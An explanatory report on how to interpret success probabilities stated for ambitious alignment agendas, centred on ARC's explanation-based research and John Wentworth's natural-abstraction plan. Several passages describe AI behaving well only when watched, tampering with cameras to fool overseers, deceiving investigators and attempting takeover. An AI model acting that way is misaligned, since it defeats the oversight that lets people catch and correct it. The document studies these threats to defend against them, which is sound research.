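# Success probabilities stated by proponents of ambitious alignment agendas

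## What a stated chance of success refers to

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of this work is on systems that already exist. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on training models to behave better. An ambitious alignment agenda is a research programme that seeks a method for keeping AI safe even when it is far more capable than people. Some of these programmes are tiny, and Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts one at between one and ten people.

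Proponents of an ambitious alignment agenda, meaning those who lead, work on or publicly advocate it, sometimes estimate its chance of success. Their estimates range from near zero to better than even. These estimates matter to funders and to researchers choosing what to work on, but two proponents who both say "10%" may be estimating quite different things.

### What the main agendas attempt

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set it out in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its example is a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. Planners pick the actions whose predicted footage looks best, and some of those actions may work by tampering with the cameras. The model's internal state would then contain information about the tampering that the footage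 does not show. ARC saw the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC now works on mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a network's inner workings good enough to predict its behaviour without simply running it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member describes the hope of using such an account to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, then training the model to lower that estimate.

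Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, agents and reasoning are, which its proponents hope will serve as a basis for alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed six problem areas in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), including how a system that modifies itself can still reason reliably. Researchers in a related area of theory, natural abstractions, try to explain how systems form concepts and when one system's concepts translate into another's.

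Provable safety aims to deploy AI only when there is a proof, under a stated model of the world, that it will not cause specified harms, or a quantified bound on the risk that it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within that model.

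Ambitious interpretability aims to fully understand how neural networks work. Leo Gao defends it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and contrasts it with pragmatic approaches, which seek more immediate value from partial understanding.

### Five events behind one number

Vera is an invented researcher whose team is looking for a way to tell whether a very capable model is reporting honestly. If someone asked her how likely her agenda is to succeed, she could truthfully give any of the percentages below.

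| Event | Vera's probability | Share of the line above |
|---|---|---|
| A method that works exists | 50% | |
| Her team finds it | 20% | 40% |
| Her team finds it before the AI that would need it arrives | 10% | 50% |
| Developers then adopt it | 5% | 50% |
| A catastrophe fails to happen because of it | 1% | 20% |

Each event includes the ones above it, so the shares multiply: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. Vera's probability for the first event is fifty times her probability for the last, though both reflect the same beliefs.

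Proponents speak about all of these levels. Gao expresses doubt about the first, writing that full understanding "might not even be possible". Even that outcome needs a clearer definition. A commenter under Gao's post asked what "full understanding" requires. If a person must be able to answer any question about the system, the commenter thought the goal unattainable, because no human can hold that much detail. Allowing plenty of time for each question did not help much, since a reliable answer must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. If the answers only have to be more robust than those of other methods, the goal is more plausible, but it is unclear why it should still be called ambitious.

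"Provable safety" can similarly refer to different results. Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a safety guarantee a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that guarantees can cover only some modules of a system. A proponent who says "provable safety will work" could therefore mean a guarantee for one module or a proof for the whole system, and could be confident of the first while doubting the second.

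Vera's table covers whether a method exists and whether anyone finds it, but leaves out whether anyone could find it with a realistic amount of effort. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, separates the bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations from the bet that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he regards as much riskier. For agent foundations, the table's first line is even harder to state, because MIRI's declared aim was to develop tools that would make later engineering easier, and such work can succeed without ever producing a complete method.

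The third line adds a deadline, usually an event in AI development with no fixed date. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written of succeeding at interpretability before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". Christiano's condition is success before broadly superhuman AI makes his team's labour obsolete. A probability with such a deadline depends on two uncertain dates, so it can fall even if the research is going no worse than expected. Suppose Vera comes to expect powerful AI sooner, so that only a quarter of her 20% now falls before the deadline. Her third figure drops to 5%, and the two below it to 2.5% and 0.5%. Someone comparing her statements from two different years might conclude that she had lost faith in the method, when she only expected the deadline sooner.

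Adoption is a separate requirement from technical success. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not sufficient unless the world implements them globally, which requires much more than one willing company. Developers could also have a method and not use it because it costs too much or makes the product worse, which is presumably why they also argue that guaranteed safe systems could stay competitive.

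The chance drops from 5% to 1% because Vera's work may not avert a catastrophe even if her team finds the method and developers use it. In many of those futures, no catastrophe was coming, or another safeguard would have stopped it. In others, the method works as intended but a disaster happens in a way it does not cover. The 1% includes only the remaining futures, where her work averts a catastrophe.

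### The chance of success and the contribution

Vera's last line comes close to a quantity that often matters more to a funder, the counterfactual contribution: how much a project changes the probability of an outcome compared with the project not being done. For a project that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe it is a subtraction:

contribution = P(catastrophe without the project) − P(catastrophe with the project)

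A team with a high chance of success can add little to the chance that its method is developed. Imagine a team that is 60% likely to finish a method that two rivals have also nearly finished. If the team disbanded, the chance that somebody delivers the method might fall only from 80% to 78%. A second team with a 5% chance of success, on an approach nobody else would try, adds almost five percentage points to the chance that its method is developed. Comparing the two teams' effects on risk also requires estimating how much safer each method would make people.

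The contribution can also be smaller than Vera's 1%, since a project may do harm. If she thinks there is a 0.3% chance that her method gives developers false confidence and so causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, her net contribution is 0.7 percentage points. The number also depends on whether "without the project" means that the staff do nothing or that they join another safety team. The second comparison will normally give a lower number.

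Christiano separately judges ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, how far success would reduce takeover risk (the probability that AI systems seize control from people), and how much ARC's working now raises the chance of success. He then states a net effect on risk. A net effect stated in "percent" can be ambiguous. A project that lowers a risk from 30% to 27% reduces it by three percentage points, or by a tenth of the original risk, and people describe both as a "percent" reduction.

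### What kind of probability this is

Vera's figures are personal probabilities, degrees of belief held by one person, since nobody can run her project a thousand times and count the successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to make degrees of belief precise, through betting. Someone's degree of belief in an event is 10% if 10 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one dollar if the event happens.

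The definition has known weaknesses, and some of them apply here. A person may have a range of prices rather than a single one. They may have reason to misrepresent their opinion. The event may also make the prize worthless. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not any money changes hands.

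Betting prices do give a reason never to assign a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that contains it. Suppose Vera priced "we find it" at 20 cents and "we find it in time" at 25 cents, with each bet paying a dollar. An opponent could sell her the second bet and buy the first from her, pocketing 5 cents. If her team finds the method in time, the two payouts cancel. If it finds the method late, Vera owes a dollar, and if it never finds one, neither side pays. She loses money in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone who states several odds for one agenda has to pass this test, but it is a weak one, since a researcher who gave 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% for Vera's five events would pass it too.

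Probabilities can be coherent without having any link to how things turn out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who helped found this view of probability, suggested a link to frequencies. If a person habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that habit is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This match between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, and the success or failure of one project cannot establish it.

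The standard way of scoring such a body of forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a single forecast of 10%:

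(0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen; (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does

Brier added the squared gaps for both categories, rain and no rain, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and doubles these values. Under either version, forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by stating the probability they believe. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09 on the simpler scale. One who rounds down to zero averages 0.10, and one who says 30% averages 0.13.

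The score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. Saying "30%" every time would have matched that frequency and scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, while the forecaster who tried to tell the wet occasions from the dry ones scored 0.19. Similarly, someone who gave every alignment agenda a 5% chance of success might be calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between the agendas.

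### Two ways of arriving at a figure

Vera's table is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project. An outside view is based on, or corrected by, how similar projects have turned out. The terms go back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* gives the example of a man who can do a fifth of a job per day and expects to finish in five days, until he remembers that he has finished every earlier job just before its deadline, and this one is due in thirty days.

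Kahneman's own illustration is better, because it involves a team of capable people with an expert among them. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that in the 1970s he assembled a group in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year they had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters, and felt that things were going well. Collins recounts in *The outside view* that Kahneman then asked the group's curriculum expert about comparable teams. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He rated their own team slightly below average. Moments earlier he had given an estimate close to everyone else's, so he had known the relevant facts and not used them. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. The project counts as a success under the second line of Vera's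 table and as a failure under the fourth.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), trace overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which bases predictions on plans and scenarios. The outside view requires deciding which cases are similar, which is also difficult. A new theory of neural networks might be grouped with attempts to solve famous mathematical problems or with young research institutes, and those groups may have different records of success. People also use both terms loosely. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* describes several senses and mentions Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 proposal to stop using the terms. In the narrow sense, a forecast is an outside view only if it draws on a record of comparable cases.

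### Four questions for any stated odds

- **What event?** The answer may be any line of Vera's table, or something between two lines, and a proponent who says only "it works out" has not chosen one.
- **By when?** A calendar date is the easiest deadline to check. "Before superhuman AI" needs a further agreement on what would count as superhuman.
- **On what conditions?** If Vera's 20% assumes that her funding continues, and she thinks that 60% likely and success impossible without it, her unconditional figure is 12%. Other proponents offer their agenda as a backup for the case where ordinary methods fail, and the chance of success in that case need not equal the chance overall.
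- **From what reasoning?** A proponent may have multiplied a chain of steps, compared the project with earlier ones, or consulted a general impression. An impression can be sound, but it gives other people no step to dispute.

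## The Alignment Research Center: from "50-50" in 2021 to about 10% in 2026

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 and returned to lead it in 2026. In 2021 he gave "like 50-50" odds on one kind of success, and in 2026 he gave about 10% on another. Because these estimates refer to different events, the lower number doesn't by itself show that he has lost confidence. Judging by an estimate from 2023, his opinion of ARC's current agenda seems to have barely changed.

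### From a tampered camera to mechanistic explanations

In the camera example from ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the lens, the predicted footage still shows a safe diamond, and only the model's internal state reflects the theft.

The obvious way to extract that information is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the internal state. People can supply correct answers for the cases they can check. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates what the internal state represents about the diamond, while the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct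 answer.

In its later work, ARC tries to explain why a model behaves well and then detect when that reason no longer applies, an approach it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano gave an example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023): a model never stabs anyone during training, but only because it checks whether anyone is watching and finds that someone is. Any correct explanation of its good behaviour must include that check. If the check later finds that no one is watching, the explanation no longer holds and software can raise an alarm. No person has to understand the explanation, which would be roughly as large as the network.

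A proof would be a good explanation in this sense, because it derives the behaviour from the network's weights one step at a time. Christiano doubts that anyone can prove interesting facts about a large network, but he told Patel that he needs only the chain of steps, not the certainty. ARC therefore looked for heuristic arguments, which are derivations that may assume, for instance, that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Mathematicians already reason this way about open problems. For example, nobody has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but there should be infinitely many if primes are scattered more or less at random at their known density.

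A staff member's 2026 account for ARC uses another example from number theory to show how this differs from sampling. Let λ(n) be +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). They check 1,000 of these numbers and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which sum to 40.

- Sampling estimate: 40 / 1,000 = 0.04
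- Heuristic estimate: 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The heuristic estimate starts from zero, since there is no apparent reason for one sign to be more common, and changes only by what the person has checked. The heuristic estimate could be badly wrong, but ARC claims that if it is, there is a reason that someone could state and add to the calculation.

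This matters for alignment because a model could behave well only when it is being tested. Sampling also can't rule out very rare events. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, supposes that testing can show a model misbehaves on at most one input in a million, which is not nearly good enough for a system that billions of people will use for years. An explanation might give a stronger bound. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, its probability is below 10⁻³⁰. If the three conditions always occurred together, the bound would be only 10⁻¹⁰, so the staff member at ARC wants to break a network into pieces that are harmless individually and unable to "conspire".

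Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around the "matching sampling principle", which holds that for any network architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. For one simple architecture with random weights, ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output with less compute than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights that an estimate designed for random networks will miss. ARC hopes to record this structure as training adds it and give it to the estimator as advice.

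The staff member acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the step from structure to advice, and that it has thought little about real-world data and even less about what behaviour to reward. They add that mechanistic anomaly detection is a low priority for now and that nobody has yet turned it into a precise conjecture.

### What Christiano put at 50-50

In an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021 (*AMA*, 2021), some months before the ELK report, someone asked Christiano which important truth few people around him accepted. He replied that he probably disagreed with them most about whether anyone could develop an algorithm that "looks on paper" as if it should align powerful machine learning systems. He put the chance at "like 50-50". He thought most people in his community didn't expect it to happen but were glad he was trying. No number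 was found for their view.

This is close to the first event in Vera's table, that a method exists. It has no deadline, doesn't require ARC to find the algorithm, and requires only that the algorithm look right on paper. That standard isn't trivial, since Christiano says that in theoretical work he normally assumes everything that could go wrong will. But an algorithm could meet it and still fail on a real network or cost too much to run. In the same session, he treated adoption as a further step and was "reasonably optimistic" about it if ARC came up with ideas that worked well in practice.

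Someone also asked Christiano that day how many ideas researchers still needed to reach reliably safe human-level AI, counting ideas about as big as using inverse reinforcement learning (inferring people's goals from their behaviour) to learn human values. His median was somewhere between 10 and 20, with significant probability on both zero and a very high number.

A deadline would also have mattered less in 2021. In an interview that year on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Christiano gave a 25% chance that AI would make the world look very different and move much faster within 20 years, and a 50% chance that it would within 40. He expected human labour to become obsolete a few years after that. On those figures, a theorist starting in 2021 had an even chance of working into the 2060s before AI took over the job.

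### The figures in between

Christiano gave odds on several related questions in a written discussion with the AI company Conjecture in December 2022, but no figure for ARC's own agenda was found there. He gave one in his interview with Patel the following year. By then ARC was searching for explanations, a project he called "crazily ambitious". He thought that if it failed, the most likely reason would be that the properties ARC wanted from an explanation were incoherent or intractably difficult to achieve. He estimated a 10–20% chance of the best case, in which explanations reflect reality and work for every application ARC had in mind. (The automatic transcript prints "1020 percent".) He considered partial results more likely but gave no number for them.

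David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, remembers a similar range. As he understood it, his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he gave them about 0%.

| Year | Event | Deadline | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Someone can develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems | None | "like 50-50" |
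| 2023 | Explanations work for all the intended applications | None stated | 10–20% |
| 2026 | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | Before broadly superhuman AI makes its staff's labour obsolete | About 10% |

The 2023 and 2026 estimates are for similar events, but the later event has an explicit deadline, which can only lower its probability. The drop from 10–20% to about 10% is therefore weak evidence of a change of mind.

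The 2021 and 2026 figures are also compatible. Someone could believe there is a 50% chance that a good algorithm is possible and a 20% chance that, if it is, ARC finds it in time, which together give 10%. Christiano may still have become more pessimistic since 2021. As the next part shows, he now gives less than even odds that ARC's particular approach is feasible, but he may only be answering a narrower question, since in 2021 he was asked about algorithms of any kind. No later answer from him to the 2021 question was found.

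### What has to happen for the 10%

*Returning to ARC* defines the "most ambitious goals" in a footnote. ARC must find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods must also work for models trained on real-world data, where facts about the environment mix with facts about the model. The explanations must yield estimates accurate enough to answer questions that sampling can't. These goals correspond to the third line of Vera's table and include neither adoption by developers nor preventing a catastrophe.

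A commenter asked what success would look like for a chess program. Christiano replied that an explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position against a given opponent, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the program stopped trying to win, this would show up only as a lower estimated chance of winning. With a more dangerous system, one could estimate the chance that investigating some incident would reveal something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when the system starts a takeover attempt.

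That answer has the same problem as the diamond example, because a system might also deceive the investigators, and the estimate would then stay low. Christiano suggests asking what an investigation would find if people first shut down all the AI. He thinks being able to answer such questions would be most of what ARC wants, though still "far from bulletproof".

He says that the plan rests mainly on two bets. One is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers "very likely to be true" because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising case. Such a case might be simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeding 99% of the time when the first analysis predicted 1%. Matolcsi finds this bet dubious. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that a certain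 kind of square grid of plus and minus ones exists for every side length divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. On ARC's view, the conjecture must either be false or have a simple explanation that nobody has found.

The riskier assumption is that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena they explain. Developers find networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors, and ARC hopes to find explanations the same way. Christiano told Patel that a programmer who writes working code has usually done most of the work of explaining why it is correct. He also argues that explaining networks looks hopeless today partly because developers use enormous amounts of computation to find a network, while the search for explanations consists of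 people looking at neurons.

That weakens the case against the bet but adds little to the case for it. Cryptography also presents a known obstacle. As the ARC staff member explains, most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to watch the network during training, before the structure is hidden. In 2026 Christiano put the odds of the tractability bet at "less than 50-50".

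He gives no exact probability for either bet, so any multiplication needs invented values. With 0.9 for the existence of explanations and 0.4 for tractability, given that they exist:

0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

0.10 / 0.36 ≈ 0.28

Both bets would succeed 36% of the time, so reaching 10% takes another factor of about 0.28. That factor covers everything else that success requires. ARC must discover the search method before the deadline and extend it from clean computational problems to real data. The estimates must be good enough, and ARC must keep its staff, funding and access to computing power for long enough.

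With these values, the leftover factor lowers the total more than either of the bets the plan is supposed to rest on. Other choices don't change this much. Values of 0.8 and 0.3 leave a factor of 0.42, and 0.95 and 0.49 leave 0.21. The leftover factor disappears only if Christiano's "less than 50-50" means something like 11%, an odd way to put it. More likely, time and execution worry him about as much as tractability does. That would matter to a funder, because money can buy more researchers and computing power but can't make an intractable problem tractable.

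### From a 10% chance to a 2% cut in risk

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. The fall is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. He says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's working now significantly raises the chance of success, but he doesn't put a number on either. If nothing else counted, the two would multiply:

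relative cut in risk = added chance of success × share of the risk that success removes

If success halved the risk, ARC's work would have to add 4 percentage points to the chance of success, since 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. That is compatible with a 10% chance of success, but it would mean that more than half of that chance would remain if ARC stopped now, because other people or later AI systems might do the work. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits towards the total, so the required addition could be lower.

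Whether success could plausibly halve the risk depends on where the risk comes from. Christiano presents ARC as a backup plan. He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control "break down" before AI is broadly superhuman, and ARC's methods would matter most in that case. But he also thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods hold up in principle and developers apply them too badly to stay safe. Both hypothetical cases below start with a 25% chance of breakdown and a 20% risk of takeover. In both, ARC's success removes four-fifths of the risk from breakdown and none of the rest, and ARC is equally likely to succeed whether or not existing methods break down.

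| | Risk mostly from breakdown | Risk mostly from poor implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk if existing methods break down | 50% | 20% |
| Takeover risk if they hold up | 10% | 20% |
| Total takeover risk | 20% | 20% |
| Risk that ARC's success removes | 10 points | 4 points |
| Share of the total removed | 50% | 20% |
| Added chance of success needed for a 2% cut | 4 points | 10 points |

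In the right-hand column, ARC would have to add 10 points to the chance of success. That equals its entire 10%, so nobody else could have had any chance of succeeding if ARC had stopped. The column's assumptions are somewhat harsh on ARC, since good explanations would surely also help developers who apply ordinary methods badly. Still, someone who expects carelessness to be the main cause of a takeover should expect a smaller contribution from ARC than Christiano does, even if they accept his 10%.

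### Disputes over the 20–30%

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* questioned this premise because they couldn't see how existing methods might have a 70–80% chance of scaling to superhuman AI when Christiano's own post begins by saying that today's systems are not aligned. Christiano replied that he uses "break down" narrowly, to mean that developers can't use a method to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. Current systems misbehave, but he doesn't think they will take over, and he believes developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

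He added that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. If existing methods have that much unused potential, a researcher might reduce the risk more by helping developers apply them properly.

The commenter was not persuaded. They thought most of what passes for alignment research was building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no method now used on production systems had any prospect of scaling further. They also pointed out that developers had run frontier models under supervision so poor that hacks of outside companies went unnoticed for weeks. Christiano replied that he counts such environments as existing techniques, along with monitoring a model's traffic and training it on documents about intended behaviour. He put a higher probability on these helping than the commenter did, and didn't think the difference was worth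 arguing about there.

The disagreement affects the value of ARC's work more than its chance of success. If the commenter is right, the probability of breakdown is far above 30%, and the world needs a backup more than Christiano assumes. ARC might also have less time, if an early breakdown led to a takeover before ARC finished the research.

Another reader thought it inconsistent for Christiano to call it fairly likely that a takeover happens even though existing methods hold up, yet put the overall risk of takeover at about 20–30%. He answered that a breakdown of those methods needn't end in a takeover, because people might find new ones or agree not to build systems they can't control. That makes the figures compatible, but his answer doesn't give the split between the two sources of risk, and the table above shows how much depends on it.

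Another objection was that even a complete account of a network's computation wouldn't settle whether the network is aligned. Whether an assistant has followed an instruction correctly can depend on what the person meant, on other people's interests and on facts that appear nowhere in the model. When another commenter asked how ARC's methods would preserve the intended meaning of a property, Christiano said that ARC currently studies computations whose meaning is precise. He said the philosophically tangled part is referring to something like "a diamond" itself rather than to what people observe of it, and that his ideas about this are "far from a complete story". ELK was about the same difficulty, so ARC has postponed its original problem without solving it.

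### Matolcsi's obstacles

ARC directed readers of its blog to Matolcsi's 2025 posts. Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in the agenda, and his main worry is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training text. They appear together because of American political history, so anyone explaining the network has to take the pairing as given.

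If an explanation-finder also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact about the training data, its explanation is useless for detecting deception. But if it accepts too few brute facts, it might never finish. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewards deeper explanations could spend its budget deriving a theory of gravity that the model never learned, and run out before reaching the parts of the network that matter for safety. When he wrote, ARC planned to focus the search where it mattered most, but he thought nobody knew how to do that.

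He had a related worry about goals. People often explain events by somebody's competence, such as when they say a shop has food because the staff are good at stocking shelves. But "the system is competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

One of Matolcsi's former colleagues conceded in 2025 that no realistic application can avoid the question of brute facts. Christiano responded to the objections in 2026, after his return, and said that ARC's answers had become much bolder. ARC now holds that everything has an explanation in a purely computational setting, and that brute facts arise only with data from the outside world. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win, the estimator should be able to derive that figure more accurately than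 someone could by playing out a batch of games. When brute facts do arise, ARC would prefer the simplest ones that are sufficient, which counts against "this model always behaves nicely" because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer has to divide a budget among the things to be explained. It looks for one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network itself, and leaves unstructured detail to an estimator that improves with more computing time. ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn within a budget, and he admits that this part has had less attention. He agrees that if a system builds another AI, ARC can't guarantee that the second one would be aligned.

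These replies answer Matolcsi's complaint that the goal was unclear, but they don't show that anyone can reach it. Christiano says the changes make the agenda look more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The changes also give the agenda a way to fail, because if ARC can't explain a network that works on a purely computational problem, it can no longer call the unexplained part a brute fact about the world.

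Matolcsi's estimate of about 0% is also not quite a forecast, because he rounded it down in view of what a higher number would commit him to. He admitted that it might sound overconfident, but said that with such high stakes, choosing a larger number only for fear of overconfidence would have obliged him to keep working at ARC, so he kept to his inside view. His objections don't depend on the estimate, however, and he also saw a decent chance that the research would produce some useful technique along the way.

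### Small models and the next 6 to 12 months

The early test is a set of very small networks named AlgZoo, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One of them has 432 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while a network with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a "huge milestone". He doubts that other interpretability methods can explain them either, but says ARC knows it hasn't finished because it has a fairly precise idea of what "explain" means.

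A commenter under *Returning to ARC* claimed to have done it already. According to a summary the commenter had an AI model write, their software calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy of about 95.3% directly from the weights and identifies every kind of error the network makes. The code was private, and nobody in the discussion confirmed the result. Even if the result is correct, it might not give ARC what it needs, a search method that still works as networks grow.

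ARC has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms for random networks. Progress there would support the matching sampling principle but provide less evidence about the tractability bet, because random networks lack the learned structure that makes trained ones hard to explain. The small trained networks are a better test of that bet. The ARC staff member writes that good toy examples of using structure would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

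Christiano writes that because ARC is now pursuing a specific and falsifiable bet, there is a "significant probability" of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the bet fails. He gives no number for "significant". The forecast applies only if ARC fails, which he considers about 90% likely, and it sets no deadline for success. He also doesn't say which networks ARC should have explained by then, although he is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training itself. If AlgZoo is still unexplained in the middle of 2027, readers will have to judge for themselves whether ARC has failed or needs more time.

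## John Wentworth's plan: better than even odds, reviewed every year

In *The Plan* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave his programme "better than a 50/50 chance of working in time". His estimate was higher than Christiano's 50-50 from the same year and, unlike Christiano's, required a method that works in practice and before powerful AI arrives. Wentworth has publicly reviewed his progress around the end of almost every year since, and by the end of 2024 he had lowered his estimate to below half.

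### Concepts that any observer would use

Wentworth's research is based on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner summarise it in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is true, a neural network trained on real-world data should form many of the concepts people have, without anyone designing them in.

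The standard example, which Wentworth sets out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. The molecules keep colliding, and every collision multiplies any error in an observer's estimate of their velocities. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, an observer who starts out knowing a velocity to one part in a trillion knows nothing useful about it after twelve collisions. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box, so after a short time those three quantities are all that anyone can use to predict the gas. This limit applies to every observer with any uncertainty about the starting conditions, so a superintelligence would predict the gas no better than a physics student, and both would summarise it in the same way.

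Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have developed a mathematical account of such summaries, which they call natural latents. A summary is a natural latent if an observer can recover it from many different parts of the system, and if the parts carry no further information about each other once the observer knows it. Temperature meets the first condition because one can estimate it from either half of the box. The gas meets both conditions, but a tree or a person is a much harder case. In 2025 Wentworth still listed basic questions about gas-like systems as open, including how to derive the laws that connect the summary quantities.

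### Reading an AI's concepts and changing its target

The plan uses this theory to find out what an AI's concepts are and then give it a better goal. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) describes the most likely successful route:

1. Understand abstraction well enough to tell which structures inside a network stand for which things in the world.
2. Look through the AI's concepts for one that would make a good goal.
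3. Write that goal into the part of the system that searches for plans, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

He thinks today's interpretability methods fall short on the first step because researchers choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron, and assume it carries a concept. He thinks researchers need to discover the right units instead. A theory of abstraction would let them build an instrument that detects concepts, and he hoped such an instrument would do for the study of minds what the thermometer did for the study of heat.

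In 2021, the goal in the second step was human values themselves. By 2022, Wentworth was also willing to aim early superhuman systems at something else, such as corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept human correction), if the AI's own concepts expressed it naturally. So more outcomes now count as success, at least in the medium term.

Developers would also have to adopt the method, and Wentworth expects little difficulty there. In a comment under the 2023 version, he predicted that if the work went unexpectedly well, he and Lorell would release a product that controlled an image generator or language model better than prompting does, and the large AI companies would offer to buy them out. He argues that poor alignment already limits what these models are worth. He may be right about controlling images, but a company could want that product without using the same technique to choose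 the goals of its most powerful system.

If networks form human-like concepts anyway, ordinary training might happen to point them at the right one. Wentworth calls this alignment by default and gives it a rough 10% chance of working. He expects the natural abstraction part to hold. The problem is the training, in which people rate a model's behaviour and developers reward it for high ratings. Raters make systematic errors, and a model that predicts ratings perfectly has learned the errors too. The 10% applies to the path most developers would follow if nobody did anything special, which is not the path Wentworth is pursuing.

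### A race between two durations

In 2021 Wentworth's median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human ability across the board, was "maybe 10-15 years". He explained how he reached his odds a year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update*. By extrapolating his gut feeling about the rate of progress, he had privately estimated that the plan would take about 8 years, with about 3 for the core concepts and 5 for getting the theory to work in practice. He then added time for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, and for other bad surprises. He doesn't say how much time he added. He calls the result an outside view, but he names no comparable projects, so it is closer to an inside view with a safety margin.

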